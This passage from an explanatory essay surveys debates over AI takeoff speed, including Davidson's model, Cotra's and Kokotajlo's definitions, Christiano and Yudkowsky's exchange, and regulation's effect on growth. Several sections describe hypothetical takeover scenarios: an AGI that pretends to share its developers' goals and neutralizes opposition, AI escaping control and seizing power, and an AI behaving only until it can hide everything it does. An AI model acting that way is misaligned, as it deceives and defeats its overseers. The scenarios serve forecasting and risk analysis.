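Perfect division of research is a strong assumption, because some research has to happen in order and some experiments require computers or factories that more researchers can't provide. Davidson's full model includes penalties for both problems, and with strong enough penalties the explosive growth disappears. The reviewer's impression was that such strong penalties don't really match evidence from the rest of the economy, but he added that 100 million artificial researchers would be so unusual that this evidence might not be a reliable guide.

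The model's dates are outdated. In it, investors start to take AI seriously around 2034, which the reviewer already thought was far too late, and AI reaches human level around 2043. The three-year figure could still be about right, because it depends on the size of the gap and the speed of progress while AI crosses it. It is best read as an early attempt to quantify takeoff, not as a current forecast.

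### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson also separated two ideas that people had often combined under "takeoff speed". Capability takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it. For economic impact, he suggested measuring from the point when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output and treating a roughly tenfold rise in the growth rate as a sign of transformation. He also proposed a simpler measure, the time it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%.

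A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If AI went from modest to superhuman ability in a year but regulators took forty years to let it into the economy, capability takeoff would be fast and impact takeoff slow. Capability takeoff could also be slow and impact takeoff fast if more advanced AI were quicker to adopt. In an extreme case, the same could happen if regulations kept AI out of nearly every industry until a system escaped human control and suddenly seized power.

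Davidson thought impact probably mattered more, but he focused on capability because fewer things influence it and his model could forecast it more reliably. That is a sensible choice for a modeller, but a three-year capability takeoff may not bring three years of visible change.

Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year after AI had automated all their intellectual work. To compare views, she supposes this automation happens in 2028.

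On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then takes months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. Cotra points out that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities over the same period would rise quickly but smoothly. So capability can rise smoothly even if the technology that people outside AI companies would see changes very abruptly.

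In Cotra's slow view, AI can't keep accelerating its own progress until machines have also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Physical technology therefore improves earlier and more steadily. The world still becomes unrecognizable within a few years of science being automated, which again is only a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's timescale. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI poses an existential risk expect no takeoff at all, with automated research adding modestly to the pace of progress or only keeping it from falling.

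### Where the clock starts and stops

Recent forecasts use more specific markers than "human level". The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads, forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder and of Top-Expert-Dominating AI. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

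Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after AI improved at coding faster than he expected. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier.

These are large changes in timelines, but they imply little change in how long AI takes to get from one marker to the other. If both dates move about eighteen months earlier, the gap between them stays about the same, so the earlier dates alone don't show that the forecasters expect a faster takeoff. The gap between two median dates is only a rough guide to the median length of the transition, because the forecasters are uncertain about both dates and the two are likely to be correlated.

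Some recent work measures the pace of takeoff by how well society can keep up rather than by level of capability. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that the world will face major decisions on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". This could be true of a takeoff lasting a month or several years, because passing a treaty or a law can easily take even longer.

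A takeoff can be several times longer or shorter depending on which milestones mark its start and end. Suppose AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030. People start calling it AGI in January 2031 because it can do most office work passably, and an Automated Coder follows in January 2032. AI matches the best experts at nearly everything in January 2033, becomes far better than any person in July 2033, and exceeds the combined intellect of humanity by January 2034.

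| Clock starts when AI | Years until AI far surpasses any person | Years until AI surpasses humanity combined |
|---|---|---|
| Can automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 3.5 | 4 |
| Counts as AGI by the loose definition | 2.5 | 3 |
| Is an Automated Coder | 1.5 | 2 |
| Matches the best experts at nearly everything | 0.5 | 1 |

All eight figures describe the same history. Two people may agree on every date in it even if one says takeoff will last four years and the other says six months.

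Cotra argues that this happens in real debates. She thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to define it mildly. A milder definition makes the date of AGI earlier but doesn't change the date of superintelligence, so the takeoff between them looks longer. In the table, the loose definition gives a takeoff of two and a half years, five times as long as the one that starts with expert-level AI. Someone who uses the loose definition seems to combine very short timelines with a slow takeoff, but has only measured the takeoff from an earlier point.

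### "Slow" takeoffs that finish sooner

LessWrong writer Raymond Arnold criticized the term "slow takeoff" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). He had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, but many people used it for a smooth takeoff, which he weakly expected to finish sooner on average. If AI improves smoothly, people can use each generation to help build the next, whereas AI that improves abruptly contributes little to AI research until near the end.

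A smooth takeoff can reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one because AI starts speeding up research earlier. Suppose superintelligence requires 100 units of research, and people working alone can do 5 units a year. In one world, AI gives no help for 18 years, by which time people have done 90 units, and then a breakthrough supplies the last 10 in a week. In another, AI helps from the start, so research speeds up by 20% each year and the total passes 100 units in the ninth year. The smooth takeoff finishes about nine years before the sharp one.

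This result depends on when the breakthrough comes. If it had come after six years and supplied the remaining 70 units at once, the sharp takeoff would have finished first. So *Astral Codex Ten* goes too far in saying that a slow takeoff will necessarily be faster in this sense. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* more carefully claims that gradual takeoff implies earlier AGI for any given difficulty of building AGI. It also describes a view on which explosive growth needs only a low level of capability, which implies that takeoff would be both sudden and early.

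Cotra remarks that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect a longer wait for automated science. This is consistent with the point above, because someone who thinks AI is hard to build will tend to expect both a later start and a slower rise in capability. If two people agree on that difficulty, the one who expects more help from early AI should expect automated science sooner.

Arnold proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. He was also happy with "soft" and "hard", which had a longer history and were harder to mishear as "short". He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had too many syllables to catch on. He worried most that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude that powerful AI was far off, and he offered to bet that the confusion would have serious consequences.

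One reader replied that slope and arrival date are different things. A Friday flight from Los Angeles to New York isn't slower than a drive that starts on Monday just because the flight arrives later. Another commenter answered that when someone asks how soon you can be in New York, "fast" naturally means "soon", and people usually discuss AI takeoff alongside the question of how soon AI will arrive. The first reader then agreed that the terms were bad, but still worried that people were confused about the ideas themselves and that new words wouldn't help much. That worry seems justified, because "smooth" has problems too.

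Another reader objected that "smooth" doesn't describe what they cared about most, the time between the first transformatively useful AI and AI that is generally superhuman. Suppose transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³ computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, a little over three times as many. If developers can increase their computing power that much in a year through steady growth, the takeoff would be smooth but last only a year. It could still be decades away, because so much computing is expensive.

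Others thought "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" all suggested that ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and stay in control. Some proposed words for where progress happens, such as "integrated" for progress through the wider economy and "isolated" for progress inside one project. These terms return to the 2008 debate's distinction between one project and many, which is useful but separate from duration and smoothness.

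A more basic complaint was that any pair of opposites gives too little information. One commenter said that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. A simple remedy is to speak of a days-long, months-long or years-long takeoff. Nobody could mistake a months-long takeoff for a leisurely one or confuse its length with its date of arrival. The phrase still needs a start and an end, because the invented history above contains both a months-long takeoff and a years-long one, depending on where one starts and stops counting. It also doesn't indicate whether progress will be smooth.

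Another participant suggested forecasting how many years it will take to reach transformative AI, then how many more years to reach fully human-level AI, and then how many more to reach superintelligence. The participant's own forecast, from mid-2024, was 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, while a friend's was roughly 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend therefore expected superintelligence in about six years instead of three, but expected the last step to take about five weeks instead of six months.

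## Soft takeoff as time and warning for people to respond

Many people ask how fast takeoff will be because they want to know whether there will be time to prevent a disaster. Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that forecasters should define takeoff with that question in mind, and that world output is a poor guide to the answer. Under his preparedness definition, takeoff is slow to the extent that people get warning, time and several chances to respond.

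### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return can come long before an AI controls anything. After that point, people can no longer do much to change how the arrival of AI turns out. He imagines a company that keeps a superhuman AI locked away because nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. Those AIs may need years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to stop them. In another example, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

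The date of the point of no return depends on who is trying to respond and what they can do. A more capable group can still change the outcome later than a less capable one can. Kokotajlo had in mind the people working to reduce AI risk, and said their influence might fade over several years. A reader of *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* objected that a "soft" point of no return, at which people could still switch AI off but lack the political will, may not be final, because political will can return.

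### Why power could come before growth

Kokotajlo treats faster growth and the point of no return as two separate effects of AI. Each requires certain capabilities and follows them after some delay. Anyone who expects the two effects to arrive together has to show that the required capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

He gives several reasons to doubt this. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be worth the money as the power behind a political faction, but it can't replace ordinary workers until it costs less than they do. Growth may also take longer than seizing power. Companies have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anyone. If only a small group of researchers is worried about it, persuading officials to keep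 ignoring them could be enough.

Some of Kokotajlo's scenarios don't involve an AI that seeks power. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI off the market, so that growth stays normal while the danger rises. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up the world economy. Kokotajlo thought that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but that none could noticeably accelerate growth, which he defined as raising it to at least 9% a year.

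All this makes it plausible that people will get no warning from output, but it doesn't show that the point of no return will probably come first. One could list just as many futures in which AI enriches the world for a decade before it threatens anyone. In 2020 Kokotajlo called his arguments inconclusive, though in a later review of the essay he wrote that the point of no return probably would come first. He also reported that Christiano was still unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so that companies could deploy each system widely before a substantially better one existed. Barnett, commenting on the essay, pointed instead to economic research on the possibility that a technology like the steam engine or the computer can lower output at first while firms reorganize around it.

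### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. Yet by the estimates he used, world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. For many peoples outside Europe, the point of no return had passed before any change was visible in world output.

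Christiano once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo answered that if the comparison holds, upheavals as large as the colonial conquests could happen before growth noticeably accelerates.

He warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and later wrote that he took seriously an objection to it from Christiano. The evidence that growth was still ordinary in 1700 is weak. Estimates from the Maddison Project, which compiles historical economic data, imply that Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Someone watching the leading countries might therefore have noticed a change that was much smaller in the world total. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output, but thought most of his argument would still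 apply with that measure.

### Five conditions and two scenarios

Kokotajlo proposed to call a takeoff slower the more fully it meets five conditions in the period before the first major potential point of no return:

- AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from, which he calls warning shots.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being adjusted copies of one model.
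- Many more people are seriously worried about the risks.
- Many projects share in the progress, so that no few of them hold all the most capable AI.
- The world is visibly strange, with many important things happening fast.

None of these is a length of time, and all five could hold within six months. Some of them may not help people respond, either. Many competing projects can make an agreement harder to reach, and a world that changes every week may overwhelm the governments that are supposed to manage it. The list describes the world people imagine when they hope for a slow takeoff more than it measures how safe a takeoff would be.

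One reader suggested a sixth condition, foreseeability. It requires that nobody builds an AI with some transformative ability while most influential people think such an AI is very unlikely to arrive within a year. Kokotajlo liked the idea and considered a broader category for how surprised the relevant people are. That would bring his definition closer to Barnett's continuous takeoff, which also depends on what people expected.

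Two scenarios show how the conditions can conflict with the output definition. In the first, new technology takes years to spread through the economy. Weaker AI is already very profitable, there have been plenty of warning shots, many different projects are competing and everyone is alarmed. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. It can neutralize its opposition much faster than the earlier inventions can affect world output, so the point of no return passes while growth is still normal. Research then speeds up, and growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30% in between. This takeoff is slow by the five conditions but fast by the output definition.

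In the second scenario, a government and a leading technology company take over the country's major computing centres and build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it soon neutralizes its opposition. It is too expensive and still too restricted to transform the economy quickly, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is fast by the five conditions but slow by the output definition, even though the four-year doubling comes too late to help anyone.

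### A definition nobody can score

Kokotajlo accepted that his definition gives no precise way to tell whether a forecast came true. He preferred to start with what matters and then try to make it precise, rather than start with something precise but unimportant.

An obvious objection to this definition is that nobody can use it to score a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of a slow takeoff and another gives 30%. Ten years later there have been two serious AI accidents, four companies are close to the frontier, and half the public is worried. Each forecaster can claim to have been right, because the definition doesn't specify how many accidents are enough or how much each condition counts. They may also disagree about which period to examine, since it ends at a potential point of no return that they would have to identify. Christiano's demand that Yudkowsky propose something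 measurable applies here too.

Defining each condition in measurable terms would help. Forecasters could predict how many companies will have a system no more than six months behind the best one, or whether an AI failure will cause a billion dollars of damage before a given date. They could score these predictions, but would still need judgement to combine them into a verdict on the whole takeoff. Kokotajlo was optimistic about finding better proxies than world output, and thought the share prices of AI companies were already significantly better, though not great.

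In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen proposes dropping takeoff speed as a concept. He sees no reason to think separately about worlds that pass Christiano's test and worlds that fail it, and would rather forecast when AI will reach particular milestones and how far apart they will be. One reply was that this would replace a real disagreement, about whether progress will be smooth or sharp, with shallow forecasts of dates. Milestone forecasts are easy to score, but they leave out most of what Kokotajlo wanted to capture.

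### Counting safety work instead of days

An earlier proposal, *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, came out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It would measure takeoff by how much useful work people can do on AI alignment between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by calendar time. Alignment is the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

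If the first human-level AI consists of simulated people who stay loyal to humanity, they could think so quickly that a transition of a few days would leave plenty of time to keep control. In a less exotic scenario, better programming tools might make every computer scientist 100 times as effective. They would then do as much research in a month as they previously did in more than eight years.

Some work won't speed up like this, because legislatures still have to debate and some experiments take time to run. The same tools would also help people make AI more capable, so a hundredfold gain in safety research wouldn't help much if the danger grows just as fast.

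The proposal suggests measuring the number of safety papers published during takeoff or the total output people produce during it, and describes both measures as anecdotal. Papers would be easy to count, but this measure would reward publishing many useless ones. A commenter objected that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, and that nobody can predict how much people will get done because crises such as the Second World War can raise output unexpectedly. The commenter concluded that, in practice, people should still want more clock time, which is fair for planning purposes.

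### Whether a slow takeoff is safer

The belief that a slow takeoff is safer is old and influential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought it looked so much better that people should perhaps prefer AI modelled on the brain. Such AI would be hard to understand, which might also make it worse at rapidly improving itself. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, gives time to adapt and respond as the key advantage of a slow takeoff, and suggests that growth might reach 10–30% a year before accelerating further. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, records a similar argument that physical limits prevent a fast takeover, giving society time to observe, debate and respond.

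Larsen complains that people assume the word "slow" implies such conclusions, including that the world will be paying attention and that alignment will be easier. Each definition gives a different reason to expect more safety, but each reason can fail.

| Definition | Why slow or soft might be safer | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Economic change alerts people | The point of no return comes before growth rises |
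| Duration | There are more months for research and lawmaking | Progress is secret, or people waste the months |
| Smoothness | Tests on one system are a good guide to the next | Each new system follows within days |
| Preparedness | People have warnings and chances to act | They ignore them |

The claim is close to true by definition only in the last row. In the second row, secrecy is a serious problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a future in which AI improves rapidly inside laboratories but spreads slowly through the economy, so outsiders see little until companies decide to deploy it. Outsiders could miss a long, gradual improvement just as easily.

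Smooth progress can help developers without giving anyone else more time to respond. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that AI capability will rise without large jumps relative to growth in computing power, data and research effort. It explicitly makes no assumption about how fast this will happen in calendar time, because automated research could make those inputs grow much faster. If ten years of progress took one year, developers could still learn from each system before building the next, but a parliament would have only that year to respond.

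A longer takeoff isn't automatically safer, even if everyone can see it happening. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having AI of a given capability in use and builds up each month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model and builds up with each gain in capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. The benefit of slowing down comes from safety research, which lowers both hazards.

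Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the step hazard for the whole takeoff is 0.20. A twelve-month takeoff then has a total hazard of 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32, or a 27% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−0.32)). A twenty-four-month takeoff has a total hazard of 0.44, or a 36% chance. But if the slower pace allows enough safety research to halve both hazards, the total falls to 0.22 and the chance to 20%. The research has to cut both hazards by about 27% for the slower takeoff to be as safe as the faster one. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a year of research cuts later hazards by almost two thirds, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

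### Hurrying now to go slowly later

Some people have argued for building AGI soon because they believe a slow takeoff is safer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case without fully endorsing it. It grants that a later start would be better if the takeoff were the same, but argues that waiting makes a slow, continuous takeoff less likely.

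One reason is that coordination may be easier early on. When they wrote, there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western and most openly concerned about risk, and more companies might join later. The other reason is compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use to train much better AI. A long pause might let this stock grow and cause a jump in capability when training resumes. They also argue that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly, and because regulators and the public tend to respond to technology they can see.

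One commenter guessed that a pause might gain six months at the current level of AI and lose three months at a higher level. If so, pausing is a mistake if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought that months during takeoff were worth ten times as much for alignment research. Neither figure is based on measurement, and whether pausing is a mistake depends almost entirely on them.

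The case also relies on several meanings of soft takeoff at once. Avoiding an overhang makes progress smoother, but smooth progress can still be quick, so the argument about overhang alone gives no reason to expect more time. Coordination could make takeoff longer if companies do agree to slow down. Public adaptation requires people to use and notice AI, which neither a smooth takeoff nor a long one guarantees. Another commenter objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so companies can't simply choose a slow one. They have more control over when it starts, so they could bring AGI closer and still get a fast takeoff.

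### Dangers of gradual change

Gradual change can itself weaken people's ability to respond. In Kokotajlo's third example of a point of no return, which takes place within a slow takeoff, many weak AI systems are already driving growth, and capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. So many people are making money that there is too much political opposition to slowing down or keeping AI out of positions of power. People treat the economic signs that were meant to warn them as a reason to carry on. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also concedes that a slow, continuous takeoff probably spreads powerful models among more actors.

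Each harmless new system also makes the next one look harmless. Thirty small steps that each carry a 2% risk of catastrophe add up to a risk of about 45%, worse than a single leap with a 30% risk. Small steps are still probably safer overall, because they let engineers notice and correct faults. But a company that is sure takeoff will be soft may stop looking for faults. It may reason that a truly dangerous AI would come only after years of obvious accidents and enormous profits, and that since it has seen neither, the model it has just finished must be safe to release.

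## Would gradual gains in capability show up in world output?

A company that waits for enormous profits before it worries about AI assumes that AI's economic value will rise well before AI becomes dangerous. Christiano's definition of takeoff relies on a similar assumption. If steady gains in AI's capabilities bring steady gains in output, a smooth takeoff will usually also be slow by his definition.

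The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that gradual gains in capability may not show up as gradual growth in world output. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. If the AI part grows much faster but starts from almost nothing, it has little effect on total output until it is about to overtake the rest. Output then looks ordinary for years before shooting up, even though AI improved gradually throughout.

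### When smooth growth counts as fast

Christiano replied with the simple model that puts the boundary between slow and fast takeoff at roughly threefold yearly growth in AI output. To see why, let people produce 1 unit every year, and let AI produce a units, an amount that multiplies by g each year. World output is 1 + a this year and 1 + g·a next year. It doubles over the year if

1 + g·a ≥ 2(1 + a), or a ≥ 1/(g − 2).

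The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI output reaches 1/(g − 2), and world output is then (g − 1)/(g − 2). Four years earlier, AI output was smaller by a factor of g⁴, so world output was barely above 1. Takeoff is slow if world output at least doubled over those four years, which requires g to be no higher than just under 3. If human output grows by 3% a year, people supply part of the doubling and the limit on g rises to about 3.2.

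| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | World output then | World output four years earlier | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.01 | Just fast (slow if human output grows 3% a year) |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | Fast |

In the last row, world output grows by about 1%, 5% and 25% in the three years before it doubles. AI's output multiplies by five in each of those years, as it always has, so Grace's measure would show no discontinuity. The takeoff is smooth but still counts as fast under the output definition.

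One reader of Christiano's reply suggested a version in which AI's value doubles each year, because that seemed to match the one-year doubling in the test. In that version, annual growth in world output approaches 100% but never reaches it, because the human part of output doesn't double along with the AI part.

### What moves the boundary

The model adds what people and AI would each produce alone. Christiano thought that together they would produce more than that sum, because they would be complements. For example, an AI that can only handle short tasks is more useful to someone who can plan a long project than by itself. He gave about a 30% chance that this difference in the length of tasks would be enough on its own to make takeoff clearly slow.

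Suppose people produce 1 unit alone, AI produces a units alone, and together they produce 1 + a + 2√a units, where 2√a is the bonus from complementarity. When a is 0.25, they produce 2.25 units together instead of 1.25. With this bonus, a takeoff in which AI's own output grows fivefold each year counts as slow, because the boundary between slow and fast takeoff rises from about threefold growth a year to about 5.6-fold. A bonus a quarter as large raises it only to about 3.6-fold. The result therefore depends heavily on the amount of complementarity, which nobody has measured for future AI systems.

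Another commenter thought complementarity was so low that forecasters could ignore it, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a program spends half its time on a step that nobody can speed up, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. Similarly, a company that keeps one person in a process has to wait for that person, so much of the gain may come only when it removes the last person. The commenter accepted that takeoff would probably be slow if this view of complementarity was wrong.

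Christiano granted that full automation might have big advantages, but thought there would clearly be some complementarity between people and AI. The balance depends on the kind of work. A lawyer can gain a lot from an AI that drafts contracts even if she has to check every one, but a thousand AI researchers working at a hundred times human speed would gain very little from a person who has to approve each experiment. Complementarity might therefore make AI's effects more gradual in the ordinary economy, but not much more gradual in AI research.

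Christiano listed other reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the simple model implies. As in Davidson's full model, doubling the number of researchers would not double their results. Investment in AI had also been rising quickly, and that growth becomes harder to sustain once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. He doubted that any of these factors would make takeoff slow by itself, but each one increases how quickly AI must improve for takeoff to be fast.

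There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Only a tiny share of people work on AI research, but companies could put half of all AI systems to work on it. Progress could therefore start to accelerate when AI does as much work as millions of people, rather than billions. If the amount of work AI does tripled every year, it would take more than six years to grow from the work of 2 million people to the work of 2 billion. In the model's terms, g could start to rise years before AI has much effect on world output.

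The answer also depends on how accountants value AI research. Suppose that over four years AI's ordinary work raises world output from 100 to 130, while AI research inside AI companies grows steadily from almost nothing. By the end, that research is worth 5 if valued at human researchers' wages, or 80 if valued by the profits it will eventually bring. World output is then either 135 or 210, so it doubles in four years only under the second valuation.

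Christiano expected that takeoff might well be fast on some reasonable measures of output and slow on others. He thought it would be fair to his original claim to value human thinking equally in every field. A more charitable method would use the values that alien accountants would assign if they looked at Earth and worked out what everything would eventually be worth. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that method. This weakens the main attraction of world output, which is that governments already publish it, because no statistical agency values output as the alien accountants would.

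He thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. If its revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, takeoff would very probably be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how to value speculative investment in AI.

### The 2021 exchange: regulation, prototypes and thresholds

All these calculations assume that people can buy useful work from AI as soon as AI can do it. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky denied this. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

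He argued that regulation limits the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, because most of the time is spent getting permission to sell it. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to, and he expected them to stop AI from building houses too. In his view, small improvements fail, and only inventions clever enough to get around the economy's rules succeed, as Bitcoin did.

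Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might ban building these things, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would. He added that AI did not have to spread through every business. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20%.

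That is a good reply to the claim that AI won't affect output at all, but the output definition requires much more. A country that produces 5% of world output would have to grow 21-fold in four years to double the world total by itself, and one that produces 20% would have to grow sixfold. A few permissive countries could therefore grow extraordinarily fast without doubling world output in four years. Other countries would have a strong reason to follow if they saw themselves falling behind, but passing new laws and building factories takes time.

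Christiano also conceded that regulation could cause a hard takeoff. He thought one would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people wouldn't or couldn't use it to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds.

Yudkowsky next objected that the AI that ends the world will probably be a prototype, because research systems are often far ahead of anything on sale. The company that built it could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but the world would end years before regulators approved the car. He added that a product with most of an invention's ideas often has almost none of its success. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year before it and had a tenth of its transactions.

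One of his examples of a prototype that broke a trend was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano thought AlphaGo broke the trend because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and he estimated that the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected AI research to attract trillions of dollars before AI became dangerous, so he thought competitors would already have found the easy gains by then. He also argued that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have taken off first.

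Yudkowsky replied that a trillion dollars might go to the wrong projects. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone else trying to improve transport, but they had the design that flew. A small group could spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Christiano's argument works best if investors know which approach will succeed, or if the whole industry is already using it. Christiano accepted that his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending $100 billion in all the years before.

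The remaining objection, which would apply even without regulators or secrets, is Yudkowsky's point that a small technical gain can have a huge effect if it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations, whereas at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. An AI's incentives could have a threshold too. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, but it would lose that reason once it could hide everything.

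Christiano answered that AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, because nothing would delay this until it was far faster. At some point, people and AI together would make progress twice as quickly as people alone. The next doubling in speed might take another six months, and the one after that three. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough for this to mean much, and asked exactly when human intelligence had been as fast as evolution.

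The reactor example partly supports each of them. As Yudkowsky argues, it shows that a small change in design can determine whether a process dies out or explodes. But the growth rate itself changes smoothly as the reactor crosses the threshold, and at 1.001 it is only 0.1% per generation. The neutron population can still explode quickly because each generation is so short. Whether the change would show up in world output depends on how long AI takes to produce an improved successor. Output growth may have time to rise if that takes months, but not if it takes minutes.

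Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10% in some year before disaster, which he thought very likely, though perhaps too late to be useful. Yudkowsky called that genuinely hard, and said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's prediction coming true. He wanted to exclude recoveries, such as a year of 10% growth after a pandemic. But even if Christiano won, that would not settle what Yudkowsky cared about. Yudkowsky could imagine a persuasive AI convincing voters to open borders and allow construction, which might double world output in four years. He thought everyone would still die when someone later built a more general AI.

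### Industries that resist technology

The economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, made a more detailed version of the argument about regulation in 2023, without Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster. He began from the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Apart from a brief improvement between 1995 and 2005, Dourado thought this was still true, despite the internet and the smartphone. He looked at large industries one at a time and asked what AI would do for each:

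| Industry | Main obstacle, according to Dourado | What AI might still improve |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local rules on land use | Perhaps construction, though he was sceptical |
| Energy | Permits, lawsuits and public opposition | Exploration, equipment design and new materials |
| Transport | Bans and staffing rules, such as those on supersonic flight and train crews | Vehicle and aircraft design |
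| Health | Clinical trials, whose cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 | The cost of getting drugs to market, though he was pessimistic about fixing trials |

Media was the one industry he was sure AI would disrupt, but it makes up about 2% of world output. Even if its real value doubled, world output would be only about 2% larger. He remembered dismissing online video as a teenager because the picture was so poor. That was a mistake, but he thought he would have been right to predict that online video would do little for economic growth.

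This method starts from today's large industries, so it can miss rapid growth that comes from an industry that is still small. A reply on LessWrong, *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, estimated that semiconductors alone could become the main source of faster growth by around 2040 if the industry grew by 30% a year, or by around 2030 if it doubled every year. An industry that makes up 0.5% of world output adds only 0.15 percentage points to growth when it expands by 30%. Its effect becomes large only after many years of such expansion, the same delay as in Christiano's model.

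Obstacles also may not last if the gains are much larger. Most voters wouldn't notice if a government blocked a technology that would add half a percent to growth. It would be harder to keep blocking one that was making a neighbouring country 20% richer every year. Dourado's examples show that governments have accepted high costs, but not that they would accept costs on that scale.

If he is right, capability could rise for decades with very little effect on output. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a short forum post, responds to people who refused to count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they expected governments to keep AI from transforming industries like housing and medicine, however capable it became. The post argues that people still need a way to describe a world with very strong AI tools that aren't making everyone rich. Rules that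 keep AI out of housing probably won't keep it out of safety research, so researchers could still get years of help from those tools. A reply suggested looking for other measures by asking which ones would have shown computers replacing typists.

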